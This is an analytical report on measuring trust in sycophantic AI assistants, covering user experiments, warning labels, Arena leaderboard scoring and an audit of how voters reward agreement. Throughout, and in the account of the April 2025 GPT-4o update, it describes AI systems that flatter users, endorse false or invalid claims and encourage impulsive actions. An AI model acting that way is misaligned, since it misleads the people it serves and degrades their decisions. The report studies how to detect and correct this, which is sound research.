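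An evaluator can also let users choose which adviser to consult, as Jaquiery did. Users choose before they see the advice, so agreement on the current question cannot affect the choice, although agreement on earlier questions can.

Asking users to pay for advice shows how much they value it as well as which adviser they prefer. A task in Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, shows how to work out a fair price. Participants earn $3 for guessing a coin toss correctly and $1 for guessing wrong, and can buy a hint that is right 60% of the time. The hint raises their chance of winning the extra $2 from 50% to 60%, so it is worth 20 cents on average. Advice that only repeats the user's own answer is worth nothing. Payment alone doesn't show whether a user who buys such advice overrates the adviser or simply enjoys the support.

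None of these measures shows whether users are right to rely on the advice. The evaluator can measure that only by scoring users' responses to good and bad advice separately. *Invisible Saboteurs* uses terms common in research on AI assistance: over-reliance is following advice that does not help, under-reliance is ignoring advice that would help, and appropriate reliance is following good advice or rejecting bad advice.

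People can tell helpful advice from unhelpful advice to some extent even without knowing the answers. In Yaniv's last experiment, half of the advice pointed towards the true date and half away from it. Depending on how far the advice was from their own estimate, the more knowledgeable students gave helpful advice weights of 0.27 to 0.33 and unhelpful advice weights of 0.18 to 0.29. Yaniv suggests that they could remember more facts that supported the helpful advice.

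Even separate scores can miss sycophancy, because we can tell whether users follow an adviser only when it disagrees with them. In the earlier example, a user is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions and an independent adviser is right on 80. Suppose the user accepts two thirds of the adviser's sound corrections and two sevenths of the mistaken ones. The table compares this adviser with one that copies the user's answers on a random half of the questions.

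| | Independent adviser | Adviser that copies half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Sound corrections offered | 24 | 12 |
| Sound corrections accepted | 16 | 8 |
| Mistaken corrections offered | 14 | 7 |
| Mistaken corrections accepted | 4 | 2 |
| User's correct final answers | 82 | 76 |

The user responds to corrections equally well in both cases, so the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance are the same, and the harm shows up only in the final answers. With the independent adviser, the user does better than they would by ignoring it (70) or always following it (80).

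These figures also assume that a user whose answer the adviser endorses would have kept it without the endorsement. In real life, the user might have reconsidered or looked the answer up. To measure the effect of the endorsement, the evaluator needs a comparison group that makes the same decisions without an adviser.

### Experiments with sycophantic assistants

*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) was an early attempt to compare stated trust with behaviour, using models that are now long out of date. In the experiment, 100 participants answered three factual questions, such as in which month Napoleon died. Half had help from standard ChatGPT and half from a version instructed to agree with them. Everyone gave a first and a final answer. They had to consult the model on the first question, but consulting it was optional on the other two.

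With standard ChatGPT, 47 of 50 people consulted the model and followed its answer on all three questions, compared with 29 of 50 with the sycophantic version. Stated trust rose in the standard group. In the sycophantic group, it fell significantly only among people who saw the right answers after each question.

Sixteen people in the sycophantic group followed the model throughout without seeing the right answers, and 15 of them said that its responses were neither reliable nor accurate. Carro counted people as following the model when they kept a first answer that it agreed with. So although the 16 seem to have relied on a model they distrusted, some may have consulted it, dismissed what it said and stuck with their own view. Weight of advice, which this experiment did not use, has the same limitation.

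The sycophancy was also so exaggerated that many participants noticed something odd about the model. Carro excluded 41% of the original participants, some of them because the model had answered accurately instead of agreeing with them. The experiment shows that blatant agreement on factual questions can drive users away, but it is weak evidence of how users respond to the milder agreement of ordinary assistants.

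Conlon and Schwardmann ran a much larger experiment with a comparison group that had no adviser. Each of the 1,510 American participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to invest or to give to a stranger, and most of the decisions affected their pay. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to one of two chatbots. The baseline chatbot resembled ordinary consumer products, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. The other chatbot had instructions to help participants feel confident in their leaning, and 77% of the considerations it raised supported that leaning.

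To measure the chatbots' influence, Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who initially leaned in opposite directions. Without a chatbot, their final decisions were on average 1.03 standard deviations apart. The baseline chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22, so it drew people away from their initial leaning even though it mostly supported that leaning. Most of the 249 researchers who made predictions about the result expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap by only 0.03, which was not statistically significant.

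This comparison still works when the adviser agrees with the person, because it doesn't divide by the distance between the person's initial view and the advice. But it cannot show why people did not change their minds. Those who talked to the more sycophantic chatbot may have ignored it, or they may have followed its advice to do what they already intended.

After each conversation, participants also rated how useful and enjoyable it had been, from 1 to 5, and chose whether to have a future conversation with the same chatbot or a different one. They knew that the researchers would carry out one of these choices for a randomly selected 1% of participants.

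| | More sycophantic chatbot, compared with baseline | GPT-5.2, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | −0.07 points | +0.18 points |
| Enjoyment | −0.03 points | +0.12 points |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | −1.5 percentage points | +5.6 percentage points |

Here people's stated opinions matched their behaviour. They slightly preferred the less sycophantic chatbot, though the difference in choices was not significant by the usual standard (p < .10). The newer model, GPT-5.2, had a clearer advantage over GPT-4o, so researchers could detect a difference that mattered to users from their choices. The baseline was already agreeable, so the result fits Naveed and Fain's finding that extra agreement beyond a model's default did not raise trust, but it does not show how people would choose between an agreeable chatbot and one that opposes them. Wanting to talk to a chatbot again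 is also not the same as trusting it, particularly when people give up nothing by choosing it and their choice has only a small chance of taking effect.

*Invisible Saboteurs* compared a chatbot that endorsed users' misconceptions with one that corrected them. The 24 participants, all students new to machine learning, used both while trying to repair two faulty models, each with four planted errors. They got worse results with the chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions, but they found the two equally helpful and reliable and relied on both for a similar share of their work.

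Participants achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the faulty model's performance with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the more sycophantic one. The 5% was not distinguishable from no improvement. Two researchers, one of whom had run the sessions, classified how participants used the advice. Over-reliance made up 47.4% of the work with the more sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the less sycophantic one. Neither the ratings nor total reliance revealed this problem, and the researchers saw it only when they separated good reliance from bad.

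Only seven of the 24 participants described a difference related to sycophancy. Several blamed themselves, and one thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because they had not asked open-ended questions. The gap in performance is partly due to the study's design, because a helper model with access to the planted errors flagged the user's wrong beliefs to both chatbots. An ordinary assistant would lack this information and might correct fewer mistakes.

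### Lowering trust with a warning

If trust drives reliance, lowering users' trust in a sycophantic assistant should make it less influential. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* tests this with 2,610 people who discussed a real conflict with an agreeable chatbot. One banner warned that the chatbot might validate users when they were wrong. A second gave the same warning and added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being. A third said only that the chatbot was an AI and not a human, and had no detectable effect on any measured outcome.

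Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right and whether they should do something to repair the relationship, such as apologise. The table shows the effects of the two explicit warnings compared with no banner, in standard deviations. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals for the measures of influence.

| | Warning about validation | Warning that adds the harms |
|---|---|---|
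| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of returning | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in having been right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Intention to repair the relationship | +0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The warnings significantly lowered both kinds of trust and how likely people said they were to return, but did not significantly change either measure of influence. The researchers conclude that warnings may offer a false sense of protection. They suggest that sycophancy may influence people by making them feel understood, a feeling the warnings did not reduce.

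The evidence for a gap between trust and influence is weaker than the title implies. The drop in performance trust (0.11) was only slightly larger than the drop in participants' belief that they had been right (0.08 or 0.09), though only the drop in trust was statistically significant. The researchers had also decided in advance to treat a warning as ineffective only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more. Of the four results on influence, only the stronger warning's effect on the intention to repair the relationship meets that standard. The intervals for the other three include improvements of 0.17 to 0.20. The warnings may have reduced the chatbot's influence and performance trust by similarly small amounts.

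The experiment also measured influence by what people said they believed and intended, not by whether they apologised. Because everyone talked to the agreeable chatbot, we can't tell from the experiment how much it influenced them, and so how much influence a warning could have removed.

### What reliance depends on besides trust

Two people who think equally well of an adviser can have good reason to rely on it to different degrees. If a judge and an adviser make independent errors and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the weight that makes the final estimate most accurate is

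best weight = judge's error² ÷ (judge's error² + adviser's error²)

where each error is a typical (root-mean-square) distance from the truth. If an adviser is typically off by 20, a judge who is also off by 20 should give the advice a weight of 0.5. A judge who is typically off by 10 should give it only 0.2, even though both judges know exactly how good the adviser is. In Yaniv's first experiment, more knowledgeable students gave an average weight of 0.20 and less knowledgeable ones 0.33, although their advice came from the same pool. Weight of advice therefore measures confidence in the adviser relative to confidence in oneself. Randomly assigning users to assistants makes a comparison between assistants fair, but it does not turn a weight of 0.3 into a level of trust.

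People may also rely on an assistant because they have no better option. One participant in *Invisible Saboteurs*, who had spent much of a session trying to make irrelevant code work, said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". An evaluator who took this reliance as a sign of trust would overestimate how highly the participant thought of the advice. An expert who trusts the assistant but doesn't follow its advice, because they are surer of their own answer, would seem to distrust it.

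Reliance, meaning how far people act on advice, differs from trust and for some purposes matters more. A company that wants to know whether its assistant helps people repair faulty code should measure how well the repaired code works. Finding an assistant trustworthy is a judgment, and users' behaviour is only indirect evidence of it.

Measuring behaviour does not remove the agreement effect either. *Trust is a two-way street* (2025) examines whether people follow advice more readily when the adviser shows trust in them, even though that trust normally has no bearing on whether the advice is accurate. An assistant that endorses a user's opinions may seem to trust the user, and so gain influence over their later decisions.

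An evaluator could test this by separating the agreement from the advice. The assistant would first discuss matters of taste, such as films or food, agreeing with a random half of the users and politely disagreeing with the rest. All users would then estimate the dates of a series of historical events and get advice that differed from their first estimates by the same set of amounts. Because the advice would never match the first estimate, the weight a user gave it could always be calculated. Sharing someone's taste in films is no evidence of knowing when the Suez Canal opened, so if the users the assistant had agreed with gave its advice more weight, the extra weight would be unwarranted.

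## What votes on arena leaderboards reward

The best-known public rankings of AI assistants come from users' votes. On an arena leaderboard, users enter a prompt, see two anonymous responses, and vote for the one they prefer. The leaderboard combines these votes into a score for each model. The main arena leaderboard is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that every major AI lab uses Arena and that its paid evaluation service brings in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year.

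A vote records a preference, which is not the same as trust. A high rank is evidence that a model is trustworthy only to the extent that users prefer responses that deserve their trust.

### From prompt to vote

A user types a prompt and reads answers from two models that Arena picks at random and doesn't name. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that the same two models stay in the chat for follow-up messages until the user votes, so a vote can also reflect how each model handled an objection.

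Arena tells voters in *How It Works* to decide which answer "best fits your needs", and asks on its help page which response they prefer. It doesn't ask in either place which response is more accurate or trustworthy, so voters apply whatever standard they like. The user with the cold would choose between a response that endorsed their plan and one that corrected it. They wanted to take the tablets, so the endorsement may well seem to fit their needs better.

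Arena shows the models' names after the vote, and according to its *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings. This keeps a brand's reputation from influencing the vote, but the voter's own opinion still can.

Some votes now come from conversations that were already under way. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of single-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that these votes began to count in May. Models in these battles can see the earlier conversation, so they may have more evidence of the user's views if they adapt to them.

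Voters judge replies to prompts they wrote themselves, so they often have a stake in the answer. Arena's video leaderboards used to let other people vote on a user's prompt as well, and Arena produced a separate ranking from the votes of the prompt writers. In March 2026, it limited voting to whoever wrote the prompt. Video prompts seldom contain an opinion to agree with, but a similar split for text would have shown whether people reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves.

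Arena publishes separate rankings for many kinds of prompts, including expert-level questions (5.5% of all prompts when the category began) and occupational fields such as medicine and law. These categories sort prompts by difficulty or subject, so a medical ranking still combines votes from users who were right about antibiotics, for example, with votes from users who were wrong.

Two newer rankings don't rely on votes alone. Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, uses signals from longer tasks, such as whether users had to correct the model. The Alignment Index, launched in October, uses three signals, which are unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims of having finished a task. It doesn't measure whether a model endorses a user's false beliefs. Votes also affect rankings indirectly. Since July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, a service called AutoEvals has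 ranked models using reward models, which Arena built from millions of its users' choices to predict people's preferences. If those choices favour agreement, the predictions probably will too.

### From votes to scores

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons. Each AI model gets one number, and the difference between two numbers gives the log-odds that one beats the other:

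ln(probability that A wins ÷ probability that B wins) = strength of A − strength of B

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Because everything is estimated together, a model earns more credit for beating a strong rival than a weak one, and two models can be compared even if they have never met. Arena then stretches the strengths onto a scale like the one for chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

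odds that A beats B = 10^((score of A − score of B) ÷ 400)

On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1,527 on Arena's text leaderboard, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon at 1,520 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 1,502. Excluding ties, Carbon should therefore win 51.0% of its battles with Argon and 53.6% of its battles with Fable 5.2. These differences are small enough that a modest advantage from agreeing with voters could change the order.

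The ranking method doesn't account for why people voted as they did. If voters like both accuracy and agreement, a single score combines the two. Arena does adjust its scores for some aspects of style. Only differences between scores matter, so a model gains from agreement only if it agrees with users more than its rivals do. If every model flattered users to the same extent, the ranking could look much as it would if none did, and the scores would not reveal the problem.

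### How often voters chose the more agreeable response

The most detailed evidence on what Arena's voters reward is an audit by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets of human choices: Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dataset, built with crowdworkers) and Community Alignment. They kept the examples in which the user had made at least one claim. Community Alignment's annotators chose among four responses at a time, and the researchers split each of these choices into pairs.

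An AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, labelled each claim's validity and scored each response from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. The steps in between are a soft challenge, clarifying questions, a neutral reply, omission of a concern and implicit validation. The gap in the table is the "more agreeable" share minus the "less agreeable" share.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred response less agreeable | Gap (points) |
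|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

In about half of the Arena comparisons, the two responses were equally agreeable, so agreement could not have decided the vote. When they differed, voters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time. The figure for HH-RLHF is also 59%, so its gap is larger only because it has fewer ties. For Community Alignment, the figure is 52%. The gap was even smaller among Community Alignment's English-language examples, at 0.7 points, so language does not explain the contrast with the other two datasets.

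On Arena's scale, winning 59% of battles is worth about 63 points. But no model is more agreeable than its opponent in every battle. Suppose a model is more agreeable in 30% of its battles, less agreeable in 18% and equally agreeable in the rest, and is otherwise as good as its rivals. If agreement caused the whole difference in votes, the model would win 51.1% of its battles and gain about 7 points, the same as Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over second place.

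The averages hide large differences between kinds of claim.

| User's claims | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +11.5 | +15.1 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +7.8 | +9.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

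In one moral or interpersonal case the researchers used to check the grader, a tenant plans to create several accounts and wreck a landlord's ratings. The landlord has ignored black mould for six months, and the tenant's daughter has fallen ill. A sycophantic reply sympathises and treats the plan as a way of warning others. A better reply also sympathises, but distinguishes an honest review from fake ones.

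Community Alignment's average is small, but among its annotators in the United States, the gap for invalid factual claims was 10.1 points. This figure comes from only 375 pairs, many of them taken from the same four-way choices.

### How far to trust the grader

The grader's verdicts closely matched those of human reviewers, but mainly on the yes-or-no question of whether a response agreed inappropriately. The 8.6-point gap depends on a finer judgment about which of two responses is more agreeable.

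Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two other AI models grade many of the same pairs. The Arena gap was similar, at 10.2 points with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 9.2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. But any two graders gave the same verdict on which response in a pair was more agreeable, or whether they were level, only 54% to 61% of the time, so the average is more dependable than any single classification. Random errors would make the measured gap smaller than the true one, while a tendency to see well-written responses as more agreeable would make it larger.

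The grader also flags inappropriate agreement more often than the researchers did. In the larger validation set, it disagreed with their majority verdict on 24 of 299 responses, and in every case it flagged inappropriate agreement when the majority did not.

The 23.4-point figure warrants more caution than the average because it is the largest of the gaps reported for particular groups of Arena votes, and the largest of many estimates is usually inflated by chance. Each published group contains more than 100 comparisons, but this one may not contain many more. With 100 comparisons and the usual share of ties, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way.

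It is also unclear what the grader counted as an invalid moral claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits claims someone can check, but not advice, taste or values where no reference exists. They also label a whole conversation by its least valid claim and can file it under several subjects. Arena conversations contain 2.5 claims on average, so some conversations filed under morality may have been labelled invalid because of a factual claim made in passing.

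The votes are probably old as well. The audit appeared in October 2026, but it cites *Chatbot Arena*, the 2024 paper that introduced the platform, as their source. Voters then were comparing much weaker models. The mix of prompts has also changed, because battles that begin mid-conversation tend to involve longer, harder questions and more coding.

### What the votes cannot show

Nobody randomised how agreeable the responses were. The two responses in a comparison usually came from different models, so they also differed in accuracy, length, tone and much else. Suppose a strong model writes clearer and more accurate answers than a weak one, and also agrees with users more often because most of what they say is true. It would win more votes and look more agreeable even if no voter cared about agreement.

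Among users who were wrong, the gap may instead understate the effect of agreement, because any credit voters gave a sound correction would have narrowed it. But a less agreeable response may have refused the request or lectured the user rather than offering a sound correction, and a voter could reasonably reject it for that.

The audit also relies on opinions inferred from users' prompts. Some people use Arena to test models and may type a false claim as a trap. A response that endorsed the claim would count as agreeing with them, even though they never believed it and would probably vote for a response that corrected it. Such voters would make the gap smaller than it is among people who state their real opinions.

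### Harmless on average, or harmful where it matters

One reassuring reading of these results is that agreement may usually win votes because it is warranted. On valid factual claims, a 14.2-point gap in favour of the more agreeable response is what a good leaderboard should produce.

The yes-or-no labels show the same pattern. In 10.9% of Arena comparisons, only the preferred response agreed inappropriately, and in 8.8% only the rejected one did. Unwarranted contradiction was much less popular. Only the preferred response wrongly challenged the user in 2.2% of comparisons, and only the rejected one did in 6.3%. Voters seem to dislike unwarranted contradiction more than they like unwarranted agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that people teach models to flatter them.

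The grader also rated how open each user seemed to criticism and how much harm an error could do. Among Arena users with valid claims, the gap was 21.8 points for those who seemed closed to criticism and 13.4 for those who invited it. With contested claims, it was 18.8 points for the closed group. The gap in Arena also rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high, although in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. If the Arena pattern holds, the less reassuring reading is that votes reward agreement most when users seem closed to criticism and an error could do serious harm.

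The one encouraging exception was that Arena voters slightly favoured the less agreeable response, by 3.5 points, when users had made an invalid claim but invited criticism.

If voters rewarded agreement only because it was correct, they would penalize it when the user was wrong. Arena's voters instead appear to have favored agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims, which is hard to reconcile with the reassuring reading, even allowing for the doubts about that group. But moral or interpersonal claims, valid or not, appear in only 18.1% of the Arena examples, so even a strong preference for bad agreement there would have a limited effect on the overall ranking. Both readings can therefore be right, because the overall text score may be little affected by sycophancy and still be a poor guide to which assistant to ask about a quarrel.

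Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, votes may favor agreement for good reasons, yet training on those votes may still teach a model to agree with users more generally. The audit did not test this, because the researchers examined the choices without training a model on them.

### When developers act on users' preferences

Developers can use Arena to choose between versions of a model before release. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows them to test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels. Once a variant has enough votes for a stable rating (at least 1,000), Arena privately shares the results and conversation data with the developer. A developer who releases the top scorer could unintentionally choose the most agreeable variant. But after 1,000 votes a score is still uncertain by about 20 points in either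 direction, so this selection would detect large differences in agreeability and mostly miss small ones.

OpenAI has described how its users' feedback contributed to a sycophantic model. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

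OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, and noted that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

Users' preferences also affected the decision to launch. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, based on measures that include thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company launched the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

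These ChatGPT users were not Arena voters, but they too were rating replies to their own prompts. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the company had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresh data. The episode therefore shows that a sycophantic model can pass a test of user preference, but not how much of the sycophancy came from training on users' ratings.

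## Adjusting or redesigning a leaderboard to separate agreement

Arena already adjusts its scores for some things that win votes without making an answer better, such as length. It could use the same statistics to adjust for agreement, but this is harder because agreement, unlike length, is often part of a correct answer.

### Style control

In August 2024, the people who ran the leaderboard asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, found that much of the answer was writing style. They added a style term to the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from the votes:

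ln(probability that A wins ÷ probability that B wins) = strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference

The coefficient γ measures how much a difference in style affects the vote, and it is estimated together with the models' strengths. If voters tend to choose the longer response whichever model wrote it, γ captures that preference, and models that write long responses lose the part of their score that came from length.

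Li and colleagues used four features: length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. They measured the difference in length in tokens, the word fragments that models process, and divided it by the two responses' combined length. A 20-token difference therefore becomes 0.02 for responses of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for responses of 20 and 40 tokens.

The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time and substantially raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama-3.1-405B. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. Length had a much larger effect than formatting.

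Li and colleagues acknowledge that the style of the responses was not randomised. An answer that works through a reasoning problem step by step is longer and may also be better, so controlling for length can remove part of the effect of quality on a model's score. They said they hoped to run randomised trials.

Style control is now the usual view, and a third-party tracker's page, *Chatbot Arena*, lists it as the default for the text ranking of 28 October 2026. But in August 2025, Arena returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary model, without style control, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026, it added two more terms to several leaderboards for battles that begin mid-conversation. One corrects for voters favouring the response on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. A rival leaderboard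 controls for loading time as well as length and formatting, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

### Sentiment control

In April 2025, Arena extended the method to emotional tone. It counted emojis and had Gemini 2.0 Flash sort each conversation's responses into five levels of tone, from very negative to very positive. With these features added, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

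Very positive responses won 78% of their battles with negative ones and 64% with neutral ones. On Arena's scale, winning 64% of battles is worth 100 points. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, so voters did not simply prefer cheerfulness. Arena suggests that some users had asked the chatbot to insult them for fun.

Sentiment control overlaps with agreement but does not measure it. The classifier was instructed to ignore the user's messages, so it could not detect whether a response took the user's side. The instructions also listed mild criticism as a sign of negative tone. A polite correction might therefore count as negative, and the adjustment would make up for some of the votes it lost, while a flat endorsement of the antibiotics plan would count as neutral. Arena said it would soon add sentiment control to every category, but the tracker describes the default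 text ranking only as style-controlled.

### A term for agreement

An evaluator could replace the style difference with a difference in agreement. A response would score 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it does not:

ln(probability that A wins ÷ probability that B wins) = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (agreement of A − agreement of B)

If γ is 0.3 and two models are equally strong, a response that agrees with the user should win 57% of the time against one that doesn't. That value of γ is plausible, since the audit by Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Arena's voters chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time, which corresponds to a coefficient of 0.36.

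Suppose one model agrees with users in 80% of its responses and another in 40%. On average, the first gains 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 in log-odds. One unit of log-odds equals about 174 points on Arena's scale, so the advantage is about 21 points, three times Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over second place.

In practice the advantage would usually be smaller. In Naveed and Fain's test, the default model agreed with users' stated views 17 percentage points more often than the accuracy-first version did, which would give it an advantage of about 9 points. Many prompts also contain no claim to agree with. If Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled from the full 50,000 Arena conversations, only about a quarter contained a claim, and the 21-point advantage would shrink to about 5 points over the whole leaderboard.

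### Why one term is not enough

A hypothetical panel of voters does not care whether a response agrees with the user, and knows the subject well enough to choose the correct response three times in four. Users make yes-or-no claims and are right 70% of the time. The two models in each battle are equally accurate and answer independently.

When only one of the two responses agrees with the user, that response is correct if the user's claim is valid and wrong if it is invalid. It therefore wins 75% of battles about valid claims and 25% of battles about invalid ones. Since 70% of these battles are about valid claims, it wins 60% overall. A regression with agreement as its only term would give it a coefficient of 0.41, although no voter cared about agreement.

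The table compares this panel with two other kinds of voter. Voters in the second row judge correctness equally well but also favor answers that agree with them, and voters in the third row respond only to agreement.

| Voters respond to | Coefficient for valid claims | Coefficient for invalid claims | Single coefficient for all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +1.10 | −1.10 | +0.41 |
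| Correctness and agreement | +1.50 | −0.70 | +0.72 |
| Agreement only | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 |

The single coefficient is almost the same for voters who care only about correctness and voters who care only about agreement, so an evaluator who saw 0.4 could not tell whether the leaderboard had a problem.

Subtracting the effect of agreement would also penalize accuracy. An assistant that is always right agrees with these users 70% of the time, and an independent one that is right 60% of the time agrees with them 54% of the time. With a coefficient of 0.41, the adjustment would lower the perfect assistant's score by about 11 points relative to the other's, even though neither flatters anyone. Length control has a milder version of this fault, because longer answers are only sometimes better, whereas a correct answer always agrees with a valid claim.

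### Separate terms for valid and invalid claims

Leaderboard designers can correct the scores by estimating one coefficient for agreement with users' valid claims and another for agreement with invalid ones. They would then remove only the credit for agreeing with invalid claims from each model's score.

Suppose the coefficient for invalid claims is 0.3, and 30% of claims are invalid. One model endorses 60% of the invalid claims and another endorses 20%. Removing the term would lower the first model's score relative to the second by 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.036 in log-odds, or about 6 points. Both models would keep any credit for endorsing users' correct claims.

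This adjustment stops a model from gaining by endorsing false claims, but it does not penalise the model for endorsing them. The user with the cold may have voted for the assistant that endorsed the antibiotics, and the regression only discounts that vote. The leaderboard needs a separate measure of accuracy to reward the assistant that corrected the user.

The coefficient for invalid claims may also be too small, because any credit voters gave for sound corrections lowers it. The experiments on ratings have the same identification problem, and collecting more votes does not solve it.

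Most importantly, someone has to decide which claims are valid. Only an AI grader is affordable for millions of battles. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader was good but imperfect, and random grading mistakes usually pull a coefficient towards zero, so the leaderboard would adjust too little. A grader may also favour its own developer's models. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do, so it would be wise to use graders from several companies.

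Many claims, such as contested claims and claims about personal experience, are neither valid nor invalid. These would need their own terms in the adjustment, and the evaluator would have to decide how much agreement each deserves, so the adjusted ranking would depend partly on those decisions.

### Ratings that cross viewpoints

Community Notes takes a different approach that does not require anyone to decide what is true. On the social network X, users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate the notes. Stefan Wojcik and colleagues described the method in *Birdwatch* (2022), which takes its title from the system's original name. It models each rating as

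rating = general level + rater term + item term + (rater's viewpoint × item's viewpoint)

The rater term measures how generous a rater is, and the item term measures how good the note seems after accounting for everything else. The product reflects whether the rater and the note take the same side. It is positive when they lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The program infers viewpoints from who tends to like the same notes, without being told anyone's politics. It scores a note by the item term alone, so a note does well only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful.

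Suppose two camps rate two AI responses from 0 to 1, and 80% of the raters belong to the first camp. Response X scores 1 with the first camp and 0 with the second. Response Y scores 0.7 with both.

| | First camp (80% of raters) | Second camp (20%) | Raw average | Viewpoint-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response X | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Response Y | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

X leads on raw averages. To adjust for viewpoint, we assign raters in the first camp a viewpoint of +1 and those in the second −1. X's ratings fit a level of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0.5, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the first camp and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the second. Y's ratings fit a level of 0.7 and a viewpoint of zero. The adjusted score is this level, which is the general level plus the item term, so Y now leads by 0.7 to 0.5.

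The result depends on placing zero midway between the camps. If zero were instead the average rater's position, which is much closer to the first camp, the first camp would be at +0.4 and the second at −1.6. X would then have a level of 0.8 and lead again. An evaluator who wants both camps to count equally has to specify that in the model.

The method works best on political questions, where opinions fall into recognisable groups. For example, it would correct for agreement in the experiment with the climate scientist, because both sides rated the same text. It is much harder to apply to an arena leaderboard.

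Community Notes collects many ratings of the same note. On Arena, only the person who wrote the prompt votes on most responses, and that one vote can't show whether a response would have appealed to somebody with a different view.

Raters from both camps have to judge the same response, rather than different responses from the same model. Pooling all of a model's ratings would solve the shortage of data, but it would reward sycophancy. A sycophantic assistant tells both supporters and opponents of gun control that they are right, so both camps would rate it highly. The method would then estimate its viewpoint as zero and rank it above an honest assistant that sometimes disappoints each side.

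Personal disputes don't divide users into opposing camps. Each user who asks about a quarrel is on their own side, and the person on the other side never sees the conversation. The method also misses mistakes that both camps share. If people of every political leaning believe that antibiotics cure colds, a response that says so will please both camps and get a high adjusted score.

### Separate questions and representative panels

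A leaderboard could instead ask about trust directly, or change who votes. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, does both with its HUMAINE leaderboard. In its study, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talked with pairs of models, compared them on several qualities, including one called "trust, ethics and safety", and chose an overall winner. The researchers recruited from 22 demographic groups and weighted the results to match census figures.

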